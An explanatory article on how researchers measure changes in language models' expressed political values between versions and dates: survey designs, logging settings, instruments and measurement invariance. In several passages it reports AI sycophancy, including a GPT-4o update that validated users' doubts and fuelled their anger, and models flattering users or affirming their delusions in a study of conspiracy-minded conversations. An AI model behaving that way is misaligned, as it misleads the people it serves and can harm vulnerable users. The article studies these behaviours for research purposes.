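# Measuring how a language model's expressed values change from version to version

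## What it means for a model's values to drift

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models. When people ask them about contested issues such as abortion, taxes and immigration, the answers often lean one way. Developers change their models every few months or more often, and the lean can change too. Value drift is a change in the positions a model's answers take, either between versions or between dates. Researchers measure it with methods that social scientists first built to study human opinion.

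### Where a model's answers come from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve these predictions. The resulting base model imitates the people who wrote the text, and it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

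Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on prompts paired with good responses written by people or other models. In preference training, the model writes its own responses, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can combine many criteria. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and adds that how much each signal counts shapes the resulting behaviour.

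The last influence, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a standing set of instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and it can have a large effect on political answers. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, saw its answers tilt to the right after xAI changed the system prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test that the Times then ran. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at successive dates. By July 11 the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's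 *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A single left–right average would have hidden part of both movements. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which suggests that the prompt caused the shifts.

### Three kinds of change

A lineage is the series of models that a developer releases under one product name, plus anyone's fine-tunes of those models. A snapshot is one fixed version, usually with a dated or otherwise specific identifier. Many users never see that identifier and instead choose an alias, a name the provider can reassign to a different version.

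A release change is a difference between one named version and its successor. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, users could see from the new name that they had a new model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reported that, on about 500 prompts, the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than GPT-4o and o3. The scores came from a judge model, a language model used to score another model's answers. The judge was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being compared, so a second judge from another developer would make the figure more convincing.

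A silent change is a difference in a model's behaviour behind an unchanged name. In the week of April 21, 2025, OpenAI rolled out one of several updates that GPT-4o received under the same name in ChatGPT. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not proactively announced it. The company began to withdraw it on April 28. "Silent" refers only to the name, so xAI's prompt changes were also silent, even though users noticed them within days. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that one model's investment decisions showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, under the same identifier.

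The remaining case is a model fine-tuned by someone other than its original developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its model R1, so others could train it further. The American search company Perplexity did so to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, and released the result as *R1 1776*. R1 may evade questions about subjects sensitive in China that R1 1776 answers in full, although DeepSeek did most of the training behind both.

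The kind of change determines which versions an investigator can still compare. With published weights, anyone who keeps the files can run the original and the fine-tune side by side. After a release change, the comparison works until the developer retires the older snapshot. After a silent change, the earlier answers exist only if someone saved them. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers cannot find out how a model would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then. They also note that companies disclose changes to system prompts inconsistently. They propose longitudinal monitoring, in which systems put the same questions to models every day or week and keep the answers.

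### Stance, value and drift

A stance is whether an answer supports, opposes or is neutral towards a stated target. Refusals go in a separate column, because a model that declines to discuss abortion has not taken a neutral stance on it. An expressed value is the pattern of stances a model takes across many questions on a topic.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, distinguish values from stances a little differently. They define a value as a hidden position underlying the model's responses, and a stance as the visible form of that position in one answer. Yet they compute a model's value on a topic by averaging the stances of its answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, say they do not regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the humans involved in their design. This disagreement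 about what lies behind the answers makes little difference to the measurement, since both groups observe only what the models produce.

An outside investigator sees only a model's replies, and cannot tell from a reply alone whether a stance comes from a stable disposition in the weights, a line in the system prompt or a hint about the person asking. Such hints have a measurable effect. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. A shift towards the views a model attributes to the person asking is called accommodation, or sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested for it by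 opening otherwise identical questions with a line that identified the asker as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican, and concluded that these audits capture sycophancy towards whoever the model infers is asking. If one snapshot leans differently for different people, its answers to any one of them are good evidence of what that person reads but poor evidence of an inner belief.

Drift is a change in a model's expressed values between two versions or dates that is larger than the measurement noise. Some noise is normal because a model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently a minute later. To measure this noise, researchers run a null test by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference apart from noise.

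### Reading one answer with three methods

Suppose someone asks a model whether the country should admit more immigrants, and it replies: "On balance, yes. Hospitals and farms cannot fill their vacancies, and most newcomers are of working age and pay taxes. Rents may rise in some cities, but building more homes can offset that."

Stance detection means automatically classifying a text by its position on a target. A reply in favor of admitting more immigrants counts as support if the target is "admitting more immigrants" but as opposition if the target is "tighter limits on immigration", so an analyst has to fix the target before scoring anything. For example, one question that Bhatia and colleagues use is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", where a plain yes is a stance against immigration.

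Argument mining is the automatic extraction of the claims and reasons in a text and the links between them. Here the main claim is that the country should admit more people, and the vacancies and the taxes are the reasons for it. The point about rents counts against the claim, and the point about new building answers that objection. A later version might keep the same stance but replace the economic reasons with a duty to refugees. Argument mining would show that the case had changed almost entirely, which stance detection would miss. Omissions matter too. One form of political bias that OpenAI scores is coverage that dwells on one legitimate view and leaves out others.

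A repeated survey asks the same questions at a later date, or of a later version, and compares the distributions of answers. In a hypothetical example, the older snapshot supports higher immigration in 18 of 20 runs, while its successor supports it in 11, gives a neutral answer in 7 and refuses to answer in 2. This would suggest a shift on one item, meaning a question and all its paraphrases. A claim about the model's expressed value on immigration would need many items, and a null test to show how much the count of 18 varies by chance.

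### Panels, cross-sections and lineages

Survey researchers use two main designs to track opinion over time. In a panel, they survey the same people repeatedly. Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel does this in numbered waves that cover different subjects. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulating survey respondents, draws on three of these waves. In a repeated cross-section, researchers survey a new sample from the same population each time.

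A panel can show changes in individual opinion that a repeated cross-section misses. If support for a policy is 50% in two successive years, a repeated cross-section shows no change, but a panel might show that a tenth of the respondents had switched from support to opposition and another tenth the other way. However, people drop out of panels, and earlier interviews can affect later answers.

Repeating the same questions on one snapshot of a model, with the same settings and system prompt, tests the instrument's reliability, meaning how consistent its results are. This is a null test that cannot show change in the model lineage, because the snapshot's weights are the same each time. A lineage therefore differs from a panel with one respondent who never drops out, since a person interviewed a year later has lived through that year.

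A language model and its successor are related but separate models. The developer may have trained the successor from a new base model, with different data and reward signals, so asking it the same questions is not like interviewing the same person twice. The successor is also not an independent draw from a population, because the same company built both models, often with overlapping data and similar guidelines. Similar answers are therefore unsurprising, and different answers do not mean that a single model changed its values.

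A thousand answers from one snapshot all come from a single respondent, so they can measure that snapshot's stance very precisely but give no margin of error for the developer's models in general. As in a panel survey, an investigator can still put every question to both versions and see which answers flipped. This comparison is valid only under measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group or version being compared.

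### Two papers from 2023

Santurkar and colleagues gave the survey approach its present form. They turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls into a dataset, OpinionQA, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options with the distribution of human answers. Their score for a question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of options and W is the average number of steps along the answer scale by which one distribution must move to become the other. If every person chooses "A great deal", the first of four options, a model that puts all its probability on the second option scores 0.67, and one that puts it all on the fourth scores 0. A simpler measure of overlap would give both models the same score.

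All 60 demographic groups in the data were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Base models best matched people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback better matched liberal, educated and wealthier people. The newest of these, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, where human groups are divided.

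Santurkar and colleagues' scores allow a rough comparison across a model lineage, though the study was not designed to track one. The base model davinci's match with liberals exceeded its match with conservatives by 0.001. In text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, the gap was 0.008, 0.019 and 0.038. The gap grew with each version but stayed small, and without a null test for it, this is a hint of drift at most. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice results may not carry over to open conversation.

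*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tests, including OpinionQA. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every OpinionQA question both times, and 27% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues also ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, and 2.8% of answers differed between runs for March and 7.0% for June. Most of the 27% therefore cannot be explained by the model's randomness, though the figure does not show whether the changes had a common political direction.

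GPT-4 changed in a different way, answering 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June. In one example, the March version chose the option that the United States would become less important in the world, while the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. This is a change in how often the model refuses to answer, and for most of the questions there is no June stance to compare with the March one.

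The cause is hard to isolate. GPT-4 also directly answered 5% of sensitive questions in June, down from 21% in March, which is consistent with the model becoming more cautious. But it had also become much worse at following simple instructions about the form of an answer, and the survey prompt included such an instruction, "Pick the best single option". Chen and colleagues count the survey refusals as an example of weaker instruction-following. If the March version treated the prompt as an exercise in choosing an option and the June version treated it as a request for a personal opinion, the prompt measured different things in the two versions.

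## Choosing which versions to compare and what to record

Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June 2023 versions because OpenAI still offered both under dated names. Anyone planning to survey successive versions of a model needs similar access to dated versions before starting. The main decisions are which model names to query, whether to use a programming interface or a consumer chat product, and how often to ask.

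### Snapshot or alias

Comparing two snapshots measures how a model changed between releases. An investigator can ask both the same questions on the same afternoon with the same settings, so the version is the only intended difference. The result may not describe the responses that users of a chat product were getting at the time, because the product can run on another version.

An alias stays closer to what the public uses, but the provider decides when it changes. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the alias chat-latest points to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the alias's release to May 28, 2026 and lists updates on June 24, August 6 and October 7. Someone who surveyed the alias on the first of every month from June to November would have tested four different versions under one name, and could also have caught an unannounced change between the listed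 updates. Google also replaces the model behind gemini-flash-latest with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email.

The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, claude-opus-4-5 is the same model as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, while newer models such as claude-opus-5 have no date in their names. Google promises only that its stable models "usually don't change". The software around a fixed model can also change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

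It helps to query a snapshot and an alias side by side. If only the alias's answers change, the investigator can largely rule out the questions, the script and the judge model as causes.

### Programming interface or chat product

An application programming interface (API) lets a program send questions to a model and collect the replies. Most researchers use one because it is easy to automate and lets them control the settings. Providers add their own system prompts, filters and tools to the chat products that most of the public uses.

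Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it is reached through the API or ChatGPT. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a user drawn to conspiracies or showing signs of mania. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each received 14 opening prompts through the API and the same 14 in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. Graders marked harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

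Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o's harmful behaviour averaged 12.70 points per turn through the API and 7.40 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5's averaged 1.95 and 2.26. A study using only the API would have shown harmful behaviour falling by a factor of 6.5 between the two models, and one using only ChatGPT by a factor of 3.3. The sample is small and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but for the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour, the direction of the result was the same whichever grader was used.

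OpenAI had presented these API models as the ones behind ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues list several ways the API and ChatGPT could still differ, including the system prompt, the safety filters and the numerical precision of the weights. ChatGPT could also pass sensitive conversations to a different model, and they found no sign that the API did this. An API survey is therefore better for isolating a change in the model, while a survey of ChatGPT is better for describing what users receive.

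Kirgis and colleagues also found a large change behind one alias. They compared their early October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied their prompts. GPT-5 graded both sets. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the balance had reversed. Results for GPT-4o, which they also reached through an alias, stayed about the same, so a fault in the procedure probably doesn't explain the change. The exact ratios are uncertain because there was only one conversation per prompt and no null test on GPT-5. Human graders scored only the October conversations and put helpful behaviour 2.6 times higher than harmful behaviour. It is also unclear from two dates whether the change came in one step or several.

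### How often to ask

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) queried five chatbot configurations through their consumer interfaces twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, High and Max. Each time, the chatbot scored 40 actions of the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. It also gave a confidence rating and a short comment for each score. This produced 16,500 judgments.

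The two runs each day were back to back, in fresh temporary chats, with the items in the same order, but that order changed from day to day. To measure drift, Vasilyev took the absolute difference between an item's scores on two days and averaged it over all items and all pairs of runs the same number of days apart. The difference between two runs on the same day serves as the null test.

For the presidential actions, that same-day noise was 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and 0.55 for Mistral. Answers one day apart differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this increase mostly to the new item order, since a day's news should hardly change a verdict on a law from 2010. The design cannot fully separate the effect of item order from that of the day's news, but a third daily run in a fresh order would. After the first day, the differences grew slowly, by 0.06 to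 0.14 points between day 1 and day 25 for every configuration except Mistral. Different chatbots asked on the same day differed more, by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for the two Opus settings, which differed by 0.38.

All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order: Obama, Biden, Trump's first term, Trump's second term. This agreement does not show that the scores are right, because the models may share errors and Opus 5 helped choose the actions.

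Against this steady background, Vasilyev found three changes in the services.

Claude Sonnet 5 behaved differently on six days between September 18 and 24. Vasilyev asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on those six days it answered August 2026. Its comments were also 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested and smaller in effect. On September 22, it answered January again and its comments were back to their usual length. What a model says about itself is unreliable, but these answers changed along with its other behaviour, which suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name.

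The change at Mistral was visible in its interface, where the "incognito" mode became "Temporary chat" on September 27 and the separate Think option disappeared a day later. Mistral's release notes confirmed that it was moving accounts to a new system. Vasilyev's daily averages changed in a single step on September 27. Comments on the actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, confidence fell by about a point out of five, and the scores moved closer to zero. This is the best documented of the three changes, and it explains most of Mistral's larger drift.

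For unknown reasons, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days between September 15 and 21. At the Max setting, it scored 14% of actions zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before September 22. Its stated cutoff, the length of its comments and Anthropic's published system prompt for it did not change. The shift appeared only in the scores, the confidence ratings and the hedging in the comments, and it ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev picked out the five days after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence that the shift was real. However, the two effort settings moved together, and a comparison of all days before the release with all days after it still showed a difference.

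A weekly survey starting on September 13 would have missed the Opus episode and caught Sonnet's on only one day, which would have looked like noise. Weekly surveys are enough to detect a lasting change such as Mistral's, but researchers need to ask questions daily to detect short episodes. To date any change, they need to ask questions both before and after it.

A cheaper daily check can fill the gaps between full surveys. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and could tell the models apart by features of the text such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. A check like this might have flagged the longer comments from Sonnet and Mistral and prompted a full survey, but it could easily have missed the change in Opus's judgments.

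### Settings to fix or log

The record should include the full system prompt, as the Grok case showed. An investigator using an API writes the prompt or sends none. In a chat product, the provider writes it, so the investigator should save any published copy on the day of the survey.

With web search on, a model's answers can draw on the day's news, so a shift between two dates may reflect new articles instead of a new model. Researchers should turn off search and other tools when comparing versions. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that account memory can tilt answers towards the user's own party. Vasilyev, like Kirgis and colleagues, used temporary chats to keep earlier conversations from affecting the answers, so neither study shows how a chatbot answers someone who has used it for months.

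Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a question before it answers. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that every behavioural test should report this setting, because one fine-tuned model showed a shift with reasoning off that almost vanished with it on. Models also differ in which levels they offer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has no "none" level, so an investigator cannot run it at the same setting as an older model surveyed without reasoning.

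Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of text. Researchers often set it to zero, which reduces but does not eliminate variation between runs, as Dima and colleagues note. Many current models no longer allow this. Anthropic removed the setting from the API version dated October 21, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value. Astra also does not return the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, which rules out the method Santurkar and colleagues used to score OpenAI's models. The practical approach is to leave every version at its default temperature and ask each question many times. If a series began at temperature zero, the investigator has to collect a new baseline at the default setting while the old model still runs.

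Language matters because models' answers are fairly consistent across languages but less so on controversial topics, as Vasilyev reports from work by Moore and colleagues. Vasilyev's own data show why the order of the questions should also be recorded.

The model that replies can depend on the user's subscription plan. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the model could change during a long survey session. An API reply usually includes the identifier of the model that produced it, and the investigator should save this with each answer instead of assuming that it matches the name requested. The time of day is also worth logging, since Sonnet 5 gave both of its cutoff dates on the same day, September 28.

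### Keeping the answers after the model is gone

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 in its API on December 11, 2026, and two GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027. Outsiders will then no longer be able to use the standard API to repeat OpenAI's comparison of political bias in these models. Fine-tuned versions will be shut down at the same time as the models they are based on.

Developers also retire the models used as judges. Kirgis and colleagues used the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 to grade conversations, and that snapshot shuts down on December 11. Anyone who repeats the study after that will need a different judge, and any difference in scores could come from the judge alone. If the raw answers were saved, the new judge can rescore every wave.

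The archive should include refusals and failed runs. Vasilyev reran the prompt in a new chat when a chatbot refused or broke the required format, so readers cannot tell from the 16,500 judgments whether refusals became more common, as they did with GPT-4 in 2023.

Developers retire models quickly. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name. Anthropic usually gives at least 60 days' notice and OpenAI six months for generally available models, while Google may give only two weeks for a preview model. Retirement dates also depend on how users access the model. OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for August 26, more than three months before its API shutdown, and Amazon sets its own dates for Claude models on its Bedrock platform.

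Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when those models are retired. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, which makes later access possible but does not guarantee it. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, is an exception. Under Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remains available to paying subscribers, and to API users on request, but Anthropic makes no such promise for other models. OpenAI directs developers who need a model after its shutdown to its sales team, which may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Google Cloud advises developers whose applications fail because a model has been retired to switch to a recommended upgrade. For most closed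 models, an investigator should assume that the model cannot be queried after its last day of service.

### A record sheet for one wave

The entries below are for a hypothetical API survey that pairs an alias with a snapshot.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | December 4, 2026, 14:05 to 15:40 UTC |
| Names requested | chat-latest (alias); gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 (snapshot, shuts down April 1, 2027) |
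| Identifier returned | Saved with each reply |
| Route and account | OpenAI API, billing account opened for the survey |
| System prompt | None sent |
| Search, tools and memory | Off; new conversation for each question |
| Reasoning effort and temperature | Provider's defaults, with their values if published |
| Language | US English |
| Questions | Question file 2; random order, with the seed saved |
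| Repeats | 20 runs per wording, in two batches for the null test |
| Signs of a service change | Stated knowledge cutoff; copy of the provider's changelog |
| Raw output | Full text of every reply, refusal, error and rerun |
| Scoring | Judge model's identifier and full instructions, stored apart from the answers |

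## Choosing the questions

Investigators commonly use several kinds of questions, and the same model can appear to hold different political positions depending on which kind they use. The choice matters more for measuring drift than for a one-off audit, because the same questions also have to work on future models.

### The available instruments

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents pick one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the site converts their answers into an economic and a social coordinate. The test is a poor basis for a new series of measurements. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) notes that it lacks scientific validation and that its scoring criteria are not public. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that it exaggerates the bias of some models, including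 GPT-3.5. It is still useful for comparing results with those of the many earlier studies that used it.

The Political Compass Test has no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave it to ten models without forcing them to choose. Even the most compliant models gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and four models gave no valid answers at all. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 argued both sides. An investigator who forces a choice therefore often records a side the model would not otherwise have taken.

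Poll questions come with human answers, so they are well suited to studying which groups a model resembles. For example, OpinionQA, the dataset built from Pew's American Trends Panel, includes a question about whether the United States will become more or less important in the world. A claim that a model has moved away from the public also needs recent human data, since the public may have moved too. Repeated polls can supply that data, but with gaps. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) used four waves of the World Values Survey, covering about 1999 to 2023, and found that the missing items were mostly politically and morally sensitive ones in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

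Moral and value questionnaires are meant to measure broader priorities. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, includes the statement "It can never be right to kill a human being" and produces scores for care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined it and two other tests in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* These questionnaires would suit a study of whether a model's priorities had changed across many policies at once, if their scores meant the same for models as for people.

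Voting-advice questionnaires match voters with parties or candidates who have answered the same questions. A typical item from the Swiss service Smartvote is "Should Switzerland introduce a national minimum wage of CHF 4,000 per month?" These questionnaires are useful for placing a model among the real parties of one country. Referenda can also supply questions. The model reads an actual proposal, such as Switzerland's ban on face coverings, with the official summary that voters received, and votes yes or no. Switzerland holds votes up to four times a year, so new items appear regularly.

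Open requests come closest to ordinary use. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) takes 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from 1.77 million opening prompts in real conversations. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, and each request has a blank for the issue. Combining them gives 2,490,576 prompts, such as "write a blog about AI regulation". A classifier scores the stance of each resulting text on a five-point scale and counts refusals separately. This method is well suited to measuring what people get when they use a model as a writing assistant.

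Fill-in-the-blank prompts can seem unnatural and skew the results. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), people ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them, and put fill-in-the-blank prompts first 24.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% for real prompts and 36.1% for model-written ones. In a test of two models on six topics, the fill-in-the-blank prompts also overstated the models' leanings when the request was meant to be neutral. Model-written prompts are a reasonable alternative, but the investigator should generate them once and reuse them. Otherwise the questions will change whenever the model that writes them does.

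*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) has models respond to 4,600 posts by ruling and opposition politicians in 23 countries, which suits a study of how models might behave on social media. The posts date from 2023 to 2026, and many will mean less to readers, and perhaps to models, as the events that prompted them grow older.

### A questionnaire and a ballot compared

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested whether two of these instruments agree. In the first part, 66 models answered Smartvote in German, and Barmettler compared 67 of their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. In the second, nine leading models voted on 48 federal referenda from March 2021 to March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German versions, which left eight models to analyse.

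For each model, Barmettler correlated the left-right positions of the six main parties with the model's agreement with each party. A value of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda. From Smartvote to the referenda, agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and 33 with the Greens, but only 6 with the centre-right FDP. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it would favour in the referenda.

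Some of the drop in agreement comes from having two possible answers instead of four, as Barmettler acknowledges. The two instruments also cover different proposals. However, the correlation moved in the same direction in all eight models, which gives the smallest p-value possible with eight models (0.008). None of the eight referendum correlations was significant on its own, so the evidence that a left lean disappeared is stronger than the evidence for a lean to the right.

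One likely reason some models look closer to the centre-right is that they tend to vote no. Grok 4.20 supported 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large supported 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will look closer to the centre-right. A new version that had only become more cautious could therefore seem to have moved right. To guard against this, a test needs similar numbers of progressive and conservative ballot proposals and separate results for each group.

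Barmettler also looked for drift on Smartvote in 12 pairs of models and found that six had moved in one direction and six in the other. This is weak evidence of stability, because the test had only about a 39% chance of detecting a tendency for three in four pairs to move the same way.

### Self-description and behaviour

A model's answers on a scale may also differ from what it does when someone asks for help. Earlier studies had found such a gap using human personality tests, which may have measured the wrong traits for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about habits of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were consistent and formed five stable groups, which Contreras named responsiveness,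 deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three judge models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models' behaviour really did differ. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Self-descriptions matched human ratings best on verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models that estimate was still compatible with zero.

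*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for values. Across eight open models, two versions of a standard value questionnaire ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation was about 0.3 between either version's ranking and one based on the probabilities the model assigned to different replies to real questions. In a study of 17 models, Jung and colleagues found that scores on tests of sexism and racism sometimes ran in the opposite direction to behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters.

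Most of these tests measure traits or general attitudes. A question about a minimum wage suits a study of political drift better, because the answer is itself a political stance. The format is still artificial, though, and Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models often gave different answers when they could write freely.

Questionnaires remain useful because they take little work to run and are easy to repeat. Twenty runs of Smartvote's 75 questions produce 1,500 short answers. The shorter version of IssueBench has 636,000 prompts, and its creators sampled five replies to each, which makes 3.18 million texts to classify per model. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) points out that fixed answer options also give numbers that are directly comparable across conditions. Poll items allow comparison with human respondents. A practical plan is to run a questionnaire often and a small set of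 open requests at each release. If only the questionnaire answers change, the investigator can report that change, but cannot yet report a change in what users receive.

### Measurement invariance

Two versions' scores are comparable only under measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard formal definition:

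F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the underlying position the questions are meant to measure, g for the group or version, and F for the distribution of the answers. The equation means that respondents with the same position y should give the same distribution of answers, whatever their group.

For a single question i, a simple model of the answer is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

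Here αᵢ is the baseline level of the answer, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the underlying position, and εᵢ is noise. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only λᵢ to be equal across groups. It is not enough for comparing average scores, because two groups that held the same position would still score differently if their αᵢ differed. When invariance fails for a single question, psychologists call it differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes this as bias or ambiguity that is specific to a group and unrelated to the trait.

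Agreement with opposite statements is a clear warning that answers may not reflect values. Someone who agrees that the rich should pay more tax should disagree that the rich are too highly taxed. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) checked for this with a 300-item personality inventory containing forward items, where agreement indicates more of a trait, and reversed items, where it indicates less. Among 20,993 people, average answers to the two kinds correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Among 56 models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so models that agreed more with forward items also tended to agree more with reversed ones.

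Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of content, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. These are shares of the differences between respondents, so they would be high for models with very similar traits even if the bias were modest. But successive versions of a model may well have similar traits, and a change in bias between them could then be mistaken for a change in values.

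Models' answers also differ from people's in structure. When people take a good personality test, its items fall into groups, called factors, that match the traits the test was built to measure. Jung and colleagues report that two earlier studies found only arbitrary factors in models' answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to values. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have inner experiences and how much it avoided socially desirable answers.

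*MindShift* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It used the MMPI, a clinical inventory with built-in checks for inconsistent answering. Models that passed the checks gave reliable scores, and prompts meant to raise or lower a trait almost always moved large models' scores in the expected direction. This shows that the models can connect the items with the traits, but not that a score without such a prompt means the same thing for a model as for a person.

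### Why two versions of one model can fail the same test

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume invariance even between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. The same applies to a model and its successor. New post-training might make the successor more agreeable, less likely to choose the ends of a scale, or more likely to treat a survey question as a request for a personal opinion. Any of these changes could affect its scores without affecting the stances it takes in ordinary answers.

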